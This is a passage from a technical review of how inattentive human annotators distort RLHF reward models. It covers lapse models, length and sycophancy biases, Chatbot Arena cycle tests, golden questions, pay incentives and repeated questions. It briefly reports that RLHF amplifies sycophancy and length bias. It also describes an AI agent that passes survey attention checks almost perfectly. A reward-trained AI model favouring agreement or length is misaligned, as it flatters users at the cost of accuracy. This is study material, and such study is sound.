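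The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at ε = 30%. Random flips are unrelated to length, so a pure change of scale would not raise the correlation. Perhaps noise obscures subtle qualities sooner than simple ones. Wu also reports 0.39 at ε = 50%, but that is a rank correlation, and the ordinary correlation there was 0.15.

In a further test, Wu reversed every label in 30% of the pairs, chosen by score difference. Reversing the pairs with the smallest differences nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those with the largest left it mostly intact. Reversing every label trains the model on the opposite of what people chose, which random carelessness never does. If attentive people split evenly on a pair, coin tosses leave the split even. The test therefore doesn't show that lapses do most harm on close calls.

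### When careless judgments follow a cue

Lapses that depend on the outputs can bend the direction of the reward, however well-behaved the features are. Suppose a fifth of judgments simply go to the longer answer and the rest are attentive. When two answers are equally good, the longer one wins with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

Under Bradley-Terry, a 60 to 40 split corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the reward model learns to score the longer response 0.41 higher. If annotators had lapsed at the same rate but chosen at random when they did, the split would have been even and the gap zero.

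A longer answer can even win the majority of comparisons when it is worse, provided the true gap is smaller than ln(5/3) = 0.51. When the gap is larger, the distortion depends on which answer is better. A longer answer that is truly better by 4 wins 98.6% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 4.23, but a shorter answer that is better by 4 wins only 79% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 1.30.

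*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), a paper about a robust loss, models the flip probability of each comparison as varying with features that include the lengths of the two outputs.

Plenty of evidence shows that reward models favor longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies that found this bias, from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present, and cites work showing that RLHF strongly amplifies a slight length skew in the preference data. It is unknown how much of the skew comes from careless annotators. Some prompts call for a long answer, and attentive annotators then have good reason to prefer one. According to the same paper, two methods that reduced the correlation with length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favor the longer response.

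Agreement with the user can work as a cue in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers annotators who tend to favor whichever response endorses the view in the prompt. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the direction of that tendency determines whether the learned reward goes up or down for agreement. Balancing the dataset with prompts from both sides of an issue doesn't remove this bias, because annotators can favor agreement on both sides. The paper conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. These annotators may read every word, so the result applies to biased judgment in general, not only to lapses.

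### What a label is still worth

Even coin-toss lapses make labels less informative. The Fisher information in a label is the squared slope of the choice probability divided by the variance of the choice. When the two rewards are equal, the Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of 1/4 and the choice has a variance of 1/4, so a label carries 1/4 of a unit of information. Lapses at rate λ don't change this variance, but they reduce the slope to (1 - λ)/4. The label then carries (1 - λ)²/4, which is (1 - λ)² times as much as without lapses.

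For λ = 0.2 the fraction is 0.64, so the developer needs 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many labels for the same precision. If the developer could identify and discard the lapses, 80% of the labels would remain, and 1.25 times as many would be enough. The rest of the increase comes from not knowing which labels are lapses.

The loss is greater on clear pairs. At a true gap of 4 and λ = 0.2, a label carries only 11% of the information about the size of the gap that it would carry without lapses, so estimating the gap equally precisely takes about nine times as many labels. All these figures assume an analyst who knows λ and fits the lapse likelihood. Plain Bradley-Terry converges on the wrong gap, and more labels don't correct it. Both the bias and the lost efficiency are familiar from ordinary logistic regression. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses*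 (2016) notes that ignoring wrong responses severely biases the estimates, and cites Neuhaus (1999) on both problems.

Reversed labels mostly can't be identified one at a time. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) imagine an analyst who, unlike a real one, knows the true gap d exactly and has to decide from one label whether it was reversed. If reversed and correct labels are equally common, the best possible rule errs with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 27% at a gap of 1. If a more realistic 5% of labels are reversed, a vote for the worse output is more likely to be an honest error than a reversed label until |d| exceeds ln 19, or about 2.94.

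### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Attention probably varies with the material, although the analysis so far has used the same lapse rate for every comparison. For example, annotators are more likely to miss a factual error deep in a long answer than an incoherent reply. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, works out what follows if some differences are harder to see than others.

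The model starts from rational inattention, a theory from economics in which people decide how much to find out before choosing and pay a cost for each bit of information. In the standard version, the log odds of choosing one option are the difference in payoff divided by the cost of information, plus a term for the person's prior leaning. Xing turns this into a simple formula for each comparison:

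log odds = b + βd

Here d is the difference between the options in "deliberative reward", which is how a person would evaluate an option after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is small when this difference takes a lot of effort to detect. The default b represents influences on the choice other than merit, such as order or format.

A comparison can be hard because the outputs are close in value, or because they differ a lot in value but people can't easily see how. A gap of 0.2 with β = 1 and a gap of 4 with β = 0.05 both give log odds of 0.2 and a 55 to 45 split, so Bradley-Terry treats both as a gap of 0.2. The second kind of comparison may well matter more for safety, since it includes cases where one answer is subtly misleading.

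Xing's formula agrees with the lapse likelihood when the gap is near zero, with β = 1 - λ. But as the gap grows, the choice probability approaches 100% in Xing's formula, whereas lapses keep it below a lower ceiling. To match a constant λ of 0.1, β would have to fall from 0.89 at a gap of 1 to 0.37 at a gap of 8.

The information in a label falls with β², as it did with (1 - λ)². Suppose we only need to tell whether the gap is +1 or -1, with an error rate of at most 5%. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 labels when β = 1 and at least 325 when β = 0.1. At β = 0 no number of labels is enough, and the votes look just like those on an evenly matched pair.

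### The cycle test and a wrong ranking

If attention is equally good on all pairs and there are no defaults, the log odds are the reward gaps multiplied by β, and Bradley-Terry fits perfectly. When attention varies between pairs, the log odds are generally no longer additive. Xing proves that one set of scores can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if they sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. For three outputs, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. This condition can fail even when people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, because the log odds of A over C may not equal the sum of the other two.

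Passing the test doesn't prove that the scores measure quality. If annotators give every output a bonus for a familiar format, the bonuses add up like rewards, so they become part of the scores and the test can't detect them.

A Bradley-Terry fit can rank the wrong item first even when the majority prefers the better item in every pair. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people easily see the difference between B and C but find it hard to compare A with either. If the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, then A beats each of the others about 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. When annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the fit gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0, so it ranks B first.

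The fit ranks B above A because B beats C much more convincingly than A does. Judged by their results against C, B looks 1.6 better than A, which outweighs A's direct lead of 0.4. The ranking also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compared A with B about one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would put A first.

Xing shows that when the log odds are close to zero, the fitted scores are approximately a weighted least-squares projection, meaning the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log odds when each pair is weighted by how often it appears. This is a special case of Pukdee and colleagues' theorem in which the solution has a simple formula. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines its scores by an unweighted projection of the same kind, so that they keep a clear meaning when Bradley-Terry is false.

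A better estimator wouldn't solve the underlying problem. For any rewards and attention multipliers, some defaults b reproduce the observed choice probabilities exactly, so one could rank C the best of the three and still fit the votes. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because rewards of 2, 1 and 0 then fit exactly as well as rewards of 100, 1 and 0 if β is adjusted for each pair. The labels then show which output people favor, but not whether a weak majority reflects a small gap or poor attention. Xing concludes that neither more labels of the same kind nor a larger reward model can separate reward, attention and defaults without further restrictions.

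The result allows β and b to take a new value on every pair, so it is less discouraging for ordinary lapses than it sounds. Assuming one lapse rate for all comparisons is the sort of restriction that can make estimation possible, provided the assumption is roughly true.

### The evidence from Chatbot Arena

The mathematics holds for the formula as given, but Xing describes the formula as a reduced form that rational inattention motivates but does not fully imply. Whether people behave this way is an empirical question. An experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle offers some support. The slope of their choices against the true gap ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so the same gap carried six times as much weight for one person as for another. However, the slope reflects eyesight and effort as well as attention, and judging angles is not much like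 judging essays.

The more relevant test uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models, dropped the ties (31% of the total) and kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing then measured the cyclic share, which is how much of the variation in log odds fails to add up around loops of models. Sampling noise alone produces some cyclic variation, so Xing compared the real votes with 2,000 sets simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. The cyclic share was 4.2% in the real votes and averaged 2.5% in the simulations, only 0.8% of which had a share at least as high as the real one (p = 0.008).

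So no single set of scores fully explains these votes, but the misfit is small. After a correction for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per vote. By Xing's approximation, the votes carry roughly 0.09 bits of preference each, so the loss is between 1% and 2%. The finding weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side, and it disappears when the analysis also includes pairs with few votes.

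Inattention is only one possible cause, as Xing acknowledges. The items here are chatbots, and each percentage pools votes from many people on many prompts. Suppose that on half the prompts, chatbot A is 4 better than both B and C, which are equal, and that on the other half, A and B are equal and both are 4 better than C. Fully attentive voters would prefer A to B 74% of the time, B to C 74% and A to C 98%. The log odds are 1.05, 1.05 and 4, so the first two don't sum to the third even though nobody has lapsed. Chatbots have different strengths, so some such effect seems likely.

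Uniform coin-toss lapses are a less plausible cause. They also produce cycles, as the outputs A, M and C showed, but hardly any when the gaps are modest. The gaps in the Arena data are modest, with log odds of at most about 1.8. With λ = 0.1 and true gaps of 1, 1 and 2, the cyclic share would be about 0.06%.

Xing also split the votes by type of prompt. The cyclic share was 8.1% for coding, against 4.5% expected from noise (p = 0.088), and 4.1% for creative writing, against 2.9% expected. Mathematical prompts showed no excess. Xing considers this order suggestive because code is hard to evaluate. But mathematics is hard to evaluate too, and it isn't obvious why it should show a smaller excess than creative writing. A stronger test, which Xing proposes as future work, would collect many votes on the same few outputs while varying how much time and help the voters get.

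## Planting attention checks among the comparisons

Votes alone often cannot distinguish a small reward gap from poor attention, so developers can plant comparisons whose answers they already know. If almost every attentive reader would prefer the first output, someone who picks the second was probably not reading. Lapses cause nearly all the errors on easy pairs, so the most obvious pairs make the best checks. These pairs also provide the least information for training the reward model, so developers pay for their labels mainly to learn about the annotator.

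### Four kinds of check

An instructed check tells people what to answer. Oppenheimer and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2009. A block of instructions told participants to ignore the question below it, about which sports they played, and click on the page's title instead. Shorter versions put the instruction in the item itself. In a comparison task, for example, the prompt might end with "please select Response 1". Such a check detects people who skip the instruction, but it does not test whether people would weigh two outputs against each other.

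Survey researchers also use bogus items, statements that no attentive person should agree with. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, planted items such as "I have never used a computer" and "I have never brushed my teeth" in a personality questionnaire. Bogus items can be hard to write because some attentive people have a good reason for an odd answer. The team picked three items for which an earlier study had found no such reason.

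Psychophysicists include catch trials that anyone paying attention should get right, such as telling apart two tones of very different pitch. They use these trials mostly to estimate a lapse rate, and seldom to exclude participants. If people guess at random between two options when they lapse, the estimated lapse rate is twice the share of catch trials they get wrong.

Golden questions, the nearest equivalent in annotation work, look like any other comparison, and only the developer knows that their answers are near-certain. Developers have to search for suitable pairs because nobody can set the reward gap between two answers to a medical question the way an experimenter can set the difference between two tones.

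Comparisons need more attention checks than surveys because they have only two options. Someone clicking at random on a six-point survey scale has a one-in-six chance of passing a check that tells them which answer to choose, so they fail at least one of three checks 99.5% of the time. With two options, they pass each check half the time and fail at least one of three only 87.5% of the time.

### How well checks find careless people

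To measure how well a check detects carelessness, researchers need to know who was careless, so Goldammer and colleagues told some participants to answer carelessly. In two experiments, 357 and 341 Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of a candidate officer and rated his personality on 60 items. A third answered carefully, a third were careless on the last 20 items, and a third were careless throughout, with orders to finish quickly without getting caught. Two further experiments each used 481 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, who rated their own personality twice. About half of them answered some or all of the second questionnaire carelessly.

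The researchers compared the planted checks with 14 indirect signs of carelessness computed from the ordinary answers, such as speed, long runs of one answer, and disagreement between two halves of the same scale. The table gives the share of careless people that each method caught at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of careful people.

| Participants and checks | Careless throughout: checks | Careless throughout: indirect signs combined | Careless in last third: checks | Careless in last third: indirect signs combined |
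| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscripts, 3 bogus items | 47% | 73% | 35% | 69% |
| Conscripts, 3 bogus items, other questionnaire | 47% | 72% | 12% | 51% |
| Prolific, 8 bogus items | 95% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Prolific, 8 instructed checks | 69% | 100% | 54% | 61% |

Three bogus items missed about half of the people who were careless from start to finish. Earlier advice was to use at most three, but Goldammer and colleagues now recommend at least eight. Bogus items can also miss people who are careless only part of the time, partly by chance. Because the items came in random order, the chance that no bogus item lands in the careless last third is 29% with three bogus items and about 3% with eight.

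The indirect signs probably work less well than these results suggest. Goldammer and colleagues apparently fitted the combined score's weights to the same answers it then classified, which would help explain the 100% result. None of the 14 signs alone beat the eight bogus items. The lower scores for instructed checks are only suggestive, because they come from a separate experiment with different people. One plausible reason for them is that someone pretending not to care may still follow a direct order. The researchers acknowledge that the acting is a limitation throughout, because people who pretend to be careless may differ from those who really are.

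Most of the indirect signs of inattention require many items that measure the same trait, which a set of unrelated comparisons doesn't include. The closest substitutes are repeated questions and response times.

### Choosing golden questions with a reward model

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for a golden question. Its answer should be nearly certain, and it should resemble the other comparisons so closely that annotators treat it the same way. Their procedure starts from the unlabeled dataset:

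1. Score both outputs of every comparison with an existing reward model, and turn the difference into a preference probability p with the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. Compute the certainty, 2|p - 1/2|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when the model has no doubt.
3. Take the comparisons with the highest certainty as candidates.
4. Have human experts read the candidates and remove the doubtful ones.

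They suggest a final set of a few dozen to a hundred. To test the ranking, they ran a Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters on six preference datasets. On the tenth of comparisons where the model was most certain, it agreed with the recorded label more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. Two smaller reward models showed the same pattern. (The labels in one of the six datasets, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4 and not from people.)

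The fourth step matters because 90% agreement with the original annotators, though good for a reward model, is too low for an answer key. Some of the disagreements are presumably lapses by those annotators, but in others the model is wrong, and a careful annotator would lose points for a correct answer.

The ranking also favors easy cases. An annotator who skims can spot an incoherent or abusive reply and still miss a false dosage in the fourth paragraph. The error rate on golden questions would then understate how often that annotator lapses on ordinary comparisons. The two requirements conflict here because the most certain comparisons in a dataset are not typical of it. A developer can add pairs whose flaw appears far into a long output, but attentive annotators will miss some of those flaws too.

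The reward model's biases are another problem. Suppose it gives longer outputs higher scores, so that the longer output is the right answer to 90% of the golden questions. An annotator who always picks the longer output then gets only 10% of them wrong, and has a 74% chance of passing a rule that drops anyone with two or more errors in ten checks. If the developer balances the set so that the longer output is right in half the questions, that chance falls to about 1%. Balancing by position and formatting works the same way.

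### The experiment on Prolific

Liu, Cai and colleagues compared golden questions with instructed checks on 90 Prolific workers. Each worker chose the safer response in nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Two of the nine were checks, and every worker saw the same two, which were the comparisons where the Skywork model's predictions were most certain. For 45 workers, the checks were unmarked. For the other 45, an extra line in the prompt announced an attention check and named the response to select. The task description explained in advance that workers would earn a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both checks right.

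The other seven comparisons measured accuracy. They also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers used only pairs where a reward model gave the dataset's label a probability above 90%. The results were:

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who got both checks right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
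| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that golden questions are better at telling good annotators from poor ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each person gave only seven answers, so by a rough calculation the four-point advantage has a standard error of at least five points, however the 45 workers in each group divided between passing and failing. With only two checks, a person who clicks at random also gets both right a quarter of the time, so the group that passed probably included some careless workers.

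At least one of the instructed checks contradicted the task. The prompt was a question about how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. Response 1 was advice against it and Response 2 was an explanation of how to do it, and workers were told in an added line to select Response 2. A conscientious worker who chose the safer response, as the task required, would have failed. This would put careful people in the failing group and narrow the gap for a reason unrelated to how easily people recognize a check.

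The other golden question shows why people should confirm the reward model's picks. The prompt was a request for an efficient way to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention. One response suggested licensed contractors and replanting programs, and the other said there was no efficient and legal way and recommended protecting habitats. A reward model gave the preferred answer a probability above 99.99%. But neither response would help a poacher much, and a careful reader could hesitate between them.

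Liu, Cai and colleagues also suggest that golden questions may encourage more careful work. The wider gap is not evidence for that, because more careful work would appear as higher average accuracy in one group of 45 than in the other. The experiment ended with the annotations, so it did not test whether training on the better workers' labels would improve a reward model.

### Where to set the cut-off

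Suppose a developer plants ten golden questions and drops anyone who gets two or more wrong. If attentive annotators always answer them correctly and lapses are coin tosses, each check goes wrong with probability λ/2. The probability of passing is then the chance of no errors plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 - λ/2)¹⁰ + 10 (λ/2) (1 - λ/2)⁹

For λ = 0.05, the probability of passing is 0.776 + 0.199 = 0.975, so a careful annotator fails 2.5% of the time. The table gives results for other lapse rates and for a second rule with four times as many checks.

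| Lapse rate λ | Fails with 10 checks, two or more wrong | Fails with 40 checks, four or more wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.3 | 45.6% | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 75.6% | 99.5% |
| 0.8 | 95.4% | nearly 100% |

Ten checks are enough to tell the best annotators from the worst, but someone who lapses on 30% of comparisons has a close to even chance of passing. Forty checks are enough to decide most such cases. Still, it isn't clear that the developer should remove this annotator, because on evenly matched pairs their labels carry (1 - 0.3)², or about half, of the information in an attentive label, provided that the fitted model allows for the lapses.

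The rule is sensitive to bad golden questions. If attentive people miss 5% of them, because the answer key is wrong or the pair is less obvious than it seemed, an annotator with λ = 0.05 fails 16% of the time instead of 2.5%. If nine annotators in ten have λ = 0.05 and the tenth has λ = 0.8, the share of careful people among those dropped rises from about a fifth with perfect golden questions to three fifths with 5% misses.

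Screening improves the fitted reward. In a hypothetical workforce where 80% of annotators have a lapse rate λ of 0.05, 10% have 0.3 and 10% have 0.8 (an average of 0.15), plain Bradley-Terry estimates a true reward gap of 4 as 2.31. The ten-check rule removes 16% of the annotators, which lowers the average lapse rate among the rest to 0.07 and raises the fitted gap to 2.90. More than half of the error remains, mostly because careful annotators also lapse occasionally.

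A developer can also keep all the annotators and use the checks to estimate the lapse rate λ, as psychophysicists do. For one annotator with λ = 0.3, ten checks give an estimate with a standard error of 0.23, which is nearly useless. For 100 annotators like those in the example, the developer can pool the thousand checks to estimate the average lapse rate to within about 0.015.

All these figures assume a constant lapse rate, but a check measures attention only when it appears. An annotator might read everything until the last fifth of a shift and then click at random. If the ten checks are evenly spaced, only two fall in that last fifth, and the annotator fails only by getting both wrong, a 25% chance. If the developer puts five of the ten there, the chance of failing rises to 81%. The raw error rate on the checks would then overstate the average lapse rate for the shift, so the estimate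 has to weight each period by the number of ordinary comparisons in it.

### Paying for attention

Annotators may respond to the rule itself, especially when their pay depends on it. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort it cannot observe. The company announces how pay will depend on the checks, and the annotator then chooses the attentiveness η that best balances expected pay against the effort of staying attentive.

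More checks can make such an annotator less careful. Suppose that effort is proportional to the share of comparisons the annotator attends to, and that a bonus for getting at least 90% of the checks right is worth exactly as much to the annotator as the effort of attending to every comparison. With ten checks, the annotator does best by lapsing on 5.6% of comparisons, which leaves a 3.0% chance of missing the bonus. With 100 checks, the best lapse rate rises to 10.5% and the chance of missing the bonus falls to 1.6%. With 1,000 checks, the figures are 15.7% and about 0.5%.

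The 90% pass mark corresponds to a lapse rate of 20%, and a more precise test lets the annotator get closer to that rate with little risk of failing. An annotator who still lapsed on only 5.6% of comparisons would fail the 100-check test about one time in 10,000, so the extra care would gain the annotator almost nothing.

Liu, Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an annotator's attentiveness is fixed and above the pass mark, the risk of failing shrinks exponentially with the number of checks n. If the annotator responds to incentives, the company has to keep adjusting the pass mark and the pay to hold attentiveness at its target. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to

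1 / √(n log n)

Going from 100 checks to 10,000 reduces this by a factor of 14. The rate is slow because of how effort affects the chance of a bonus. A little more effort raises that chance most when the annotator's attentiveness is at the pass mark. The gain falls off on either side in a bell-shaped curve, which narrows as the number of checks n grows. The annotator stops where the gain no longer justifies more effort, at a distance of order √(log n / n) above the mark. Some risk of failing always remains, and the company has to compensate annotators for it because the model assumes they dislike uncertain pay.

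The company can avoid a pass mark by paying for each correct check. Under such a linear contract, its loss compared with observing attentiveness directly is of order 1/n, where n is the number of checks. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no contract can improve on that order. The payments have to be steep, though, because someone tossing a coin gets half the checks right anyway. The difference in pay between none right and all right must be at least twice the marginal cost of effort. In the example above, spreading the same bonus over the checks would leave the annotator better off clicking at random. Liu, Cai and colleagues add that a pass mark gives the company firmer control over how attentive people will be.

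In theory, a single check would be enough if annotators cared only about average pay, because the company could attach a large payment to it. But people who rely on annotation work for their income would probably mind having a large payment depend on one check.

The certainty of the answers matters for pay as well. If attentive people choose the keyed answer with probability q, an annotator gets a check right with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c = 2q - 1. The information that one check gives about η is then

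c² / (1 - c²η²)

At η = 0.9, this is 5.3 for a check that attentive people always get right and 0.31 for one they get right 75% of the time. Under a linear contract, the company would need about 17 checks of the second kind to replace one of the first.

### Do higher stakes reduce lapses?

Economic theory suggests that attention should rise with the stakes. In *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, Zhang (2025) models a person who earns a payoff for correct answers and bears a cost for telling similar stimuli apart. Zhang computed this person's best strategy at four payoff levels, simulated 100 choices at each of 19 stimulus levels, and fitted the usual psychometric function. As the payoff doubled from each level to the next, the fitted lapse rate at each end of the curve fell from 0.21 to 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01.

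These figures are error rates from simulated choices, so they show what the theory predicts, not how annotators behave. Zhang's model contains no coin-toss lapses. The simulated person makes mistakes on easy stimuli because greater precision isn't worth the effort, and the fitted function can account for those mistakes only through its lapse rate. If the errors did come from coin-toss lapses, 0.21 would mean inattention on 42% of trials.

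If real annotators respond in a similar way, a lapse rate measured under one pay scheme does not apply under another. The same problem arises within a single task when a bonus depends only on the golden questions and annotators can recognize them. Errors on those questions then reflect how attentive annotators are when the bonus is at stake, which it isn't for the other comparisons.

Some designs deliberately show annotators which questions are checks. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* studied openly marked golden questions in an object-detection task. Testing people both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses helped further. Visible checks can therefore work as training and as a deterrent, but they are a poor basis for estimating λ.

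### When annotators recognize the checks, or let AI answer them

Annotators can also find hidden checks by sharing information. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018), describe an attack that exploits the small number of golden questions. The same ones keep recurring, so workers who pool the questions they have seen can infer which are golden.

Annotators can identify many of the golden questions by comparing their assignments. Suppose a developer has 50 golden questions, shows ten at random to each annotator, and gives every ordinary comparison to only one person. Any comparison that two colleagues have both seen must be a check. Ten colleagues can identify about 62% of the set, and twenty can identify 93%. The developer can make this inference less reliable by giving some ordinary comparisons to several people or by replacing the golden questions often. Replacing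 them is cheaper when a reward model proposes new ones.

In a later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, the same researchers built the system as a browser plug-in connected to a shared server. They report that it withstands various kinds of randomization and even automatically generated golden questions. When they tested it, workers spent more time on the questions the plug-in flagged but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. A group that set out to cheat might behave differently, but in either case the flagged questions no longer measure ordinary attention.

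AI tools are a more serious problem because they can pass a check without recognizing it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. Golden questions are probably no harder for such an agent. A tool that picks the right output 99% of the time would fail the ten-check rule only 0.4% of the time, less often than a careful person. Choosing golden questions with a reward model may make this worse, because AI models are most likely to agree on the pairs chosen this way.

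An agent can pass attention checks, but this does not show that many survey respondents are agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study whose answer was "not yet". Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, which has an interest in that answer, but Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher who studies the integrity of survey data, called the analysis rigorous. She thinks the problem also includes coordinated fraud by people, some of whom use language models. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how a researcher named Litman invited suspected bots to video interviews and found that they were people in other countries, often with little English, who were filling in surveys for money.

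This evidence is about survey respondents. Annotators who compare chatbot outputs do longer and more tiring work, and some contractors have admitted to using AI for it. If they submit the tool's choices as their own, their lapse rate estimated from golden questions will be low, but the reward model will learn the tool's preferences.

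## Reading inattention from repeated questions and response times

Golden questions need a known answer, and the pairs with the most certain answers are unusually easy. Researchers can also look for inattention in ordinary comparisons by checking whether annotators make the same choice when a pair is repeated and how long they take to choose. Neither check requires knowing which output is better, but each relies on an assumption about how attentive people behave.

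### Showing a comparison twice

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring. The developer picks some comparisons at random, shows each one to the same annotator a second time, and counts how often the two choices agree. If the annotator ignores the pair, both choices are coin tosses and agree half the time. If the annotator attends, they agree with probability 1 - δ/2. The inconsistency δ allows for people who read carefully and still change their minds. It is 0 for someone who always repeats a careful choice, and 1 for someone whose careful choices match no more often than chance. An annotator who attends with probability η therefore agrees with their earlier choice with probability

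η(1 - δ/2) + (1 - η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 - δ)/2

Suppose an annotator gives the same answer to 44 of 50 repeated questions, and δ is 0.1. Agreement is 0.88, so η = (2 × 0.88 - 1)/0.9, or 0.84. The agreement rate has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12/50) = 0.046, and multiplying by 2/0.9 gives a standard error of 0.10 for η. The best estimate of the lapse rate, 1 - η, is 16%, but anything from zero to about 35% is plausible.

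A wrong δ shifts the estimated lapse rate just as much. The same 44 agreements imply a lapse rate of 24% if δ is 0, 5% if δ is 0.2, and 0% if δ is 0.24. More repeats don't help, because they only make the estimate of the product η(1 - δ) more precise.

There is little evidence on the value of δ for chatbot outputs, but it suggests that 0.1 is optimistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all ten were attentive throughout, the formula would put δ at 0.64, though it doesn't quite apply because participants could also answer "about the same". Choices of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs in which people had judged one answer "much better".

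Golden questions can help to estimate δ. If a group's average attentiveness, estimated from golden questions, is 0.95, and the group repeats 88% of its choices, then 1 - δ = (2 × 0.88 - 1)/0.95 = 0.8 and δ is 0.2. This assumes that people pay the same attention to golden questions as to repeated ones.

Liu and colleagues also assume that attention is the same at both showings, so the annotator attends either both times or neither time. If the second showing comes hours later, it seems more natural to let attention vary independently. The annotator then attends both times with probability η², which replaces η in the formula. The 44 agreements give η² = 0.84 and η = 0.92, so the lapse rate is 8%, about half the earlier estimate.

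### What a repeat can miss

An annotator who always clicks left looks perfectly consistent if the software keeps both outputs in the same positions when it repeats a question. With δ = 0.1, the formula then gives an impossible η of 1.11. If the software swaps the positions on every repeat, the same annotator picks the other output each time, so their agreement rate is zero.

Swapping the sides on a random half of the repeats works better. Suppose an annotator lapses on 20% of comparisons and always clicks left during a lapse, and δ is 0.1. Agreement is 96% on the repeats with unchanged sides and 76% on the swapped ones. The average, 86%, gives the correct η of 0.8, and the 20-point difference shows the preference for the left. The average is correct for any side preference. If a careless annotator clicks left with probability q, the two choices agree with probability q² + (1 - q)² when the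 sides are unchanged and 2q(1 - q) when they are swapped, and these probabilities average 1/2 for every q.

Swapping the order of the outputs doesn't catch annotators who always choose the longer one or copy an AI tool's choice, and paying a bonus for consistency would reward these habits.

Annotators may also recognize a pair and repeat their earlier answer from memory. A longer delay makes this less likely, but it also gives people more time to change their minds, which raises δ. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines a long delay with reversed order in a related task, where people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the kind of similarity, and the two ratings never differed by more than one point.

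Similar prompts are a poor substitute for exact repeats. The replies to them often differ too, as in the PRISM ratings, so annotators may deliberately give them different scores, which would hide any effect of lapses.

### Repeats compared with expert audits

The usual alternative is an audit, in which an expert relabels a sample of each annotator's work. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an audit needs to tell a fully attentive annotator from a less attentive one. They assumed, unrealistically, that the auditor knows exactly how likely an attentive person is to choose each output. Even with this advantage, the auditor would need 100 to 500 labels per annotator on PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra, where many comparisons are close, and far fewer on Skywork. In Liu and colleagues' example, an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week and is reviewed weekly. If experts have to examine several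 hundred of those comparisons, the company might as well hire the experts to do the annotation.

A real expert doesn't know these probabilities and simply makes a choice. The annotator agrees with that choice with probability (1 + cη)/2, where

c = 4(p - 1/2)(pₑ - 1/2)

and p and pₑ are the probabilities that the annotator, when attentive, and the expert choose the first output. If both are 75%, c is only 0.25. Suppose the developer wants to tell η = 0.8 from η = 1 with a 5% risk of error either way. By a rough calculation, this takes about 4,100 audited labels but only about 110 repeats if δ is 0.1.

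The advantage depends on why p is 75%. If three quarters of people firmly prefer the first output and the rest firmly prefer the second, each person repeats their own choice, so δ is small and repeats are much better than audits. If instead every individual wavers and picks the first output three times in four, two careful choices by the same person differ with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, so δ is 0.75 and 1 - δ is 0.25. This equals c for the audit, so a repeat is worth no more than an audited label.

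Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, because a committed annotator should be consistent over time. On that assumption, they find that repeats work better than audits over a wide range of sample sizes, most clearly on PKU. They calculated this comparison for several assumed values of δ, so it doesn't show how consistent real annotators are. The three-day retest suggests that annotators often change their answers, but it included only ten people.

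Repeated questions have the advantage of needing no expert, whatever the value of δ. They also don't penalize unusual tastes. But a careful annotator who knows nothing about drug interactions may pick the same false explanation twice, and only an audit would catch that.

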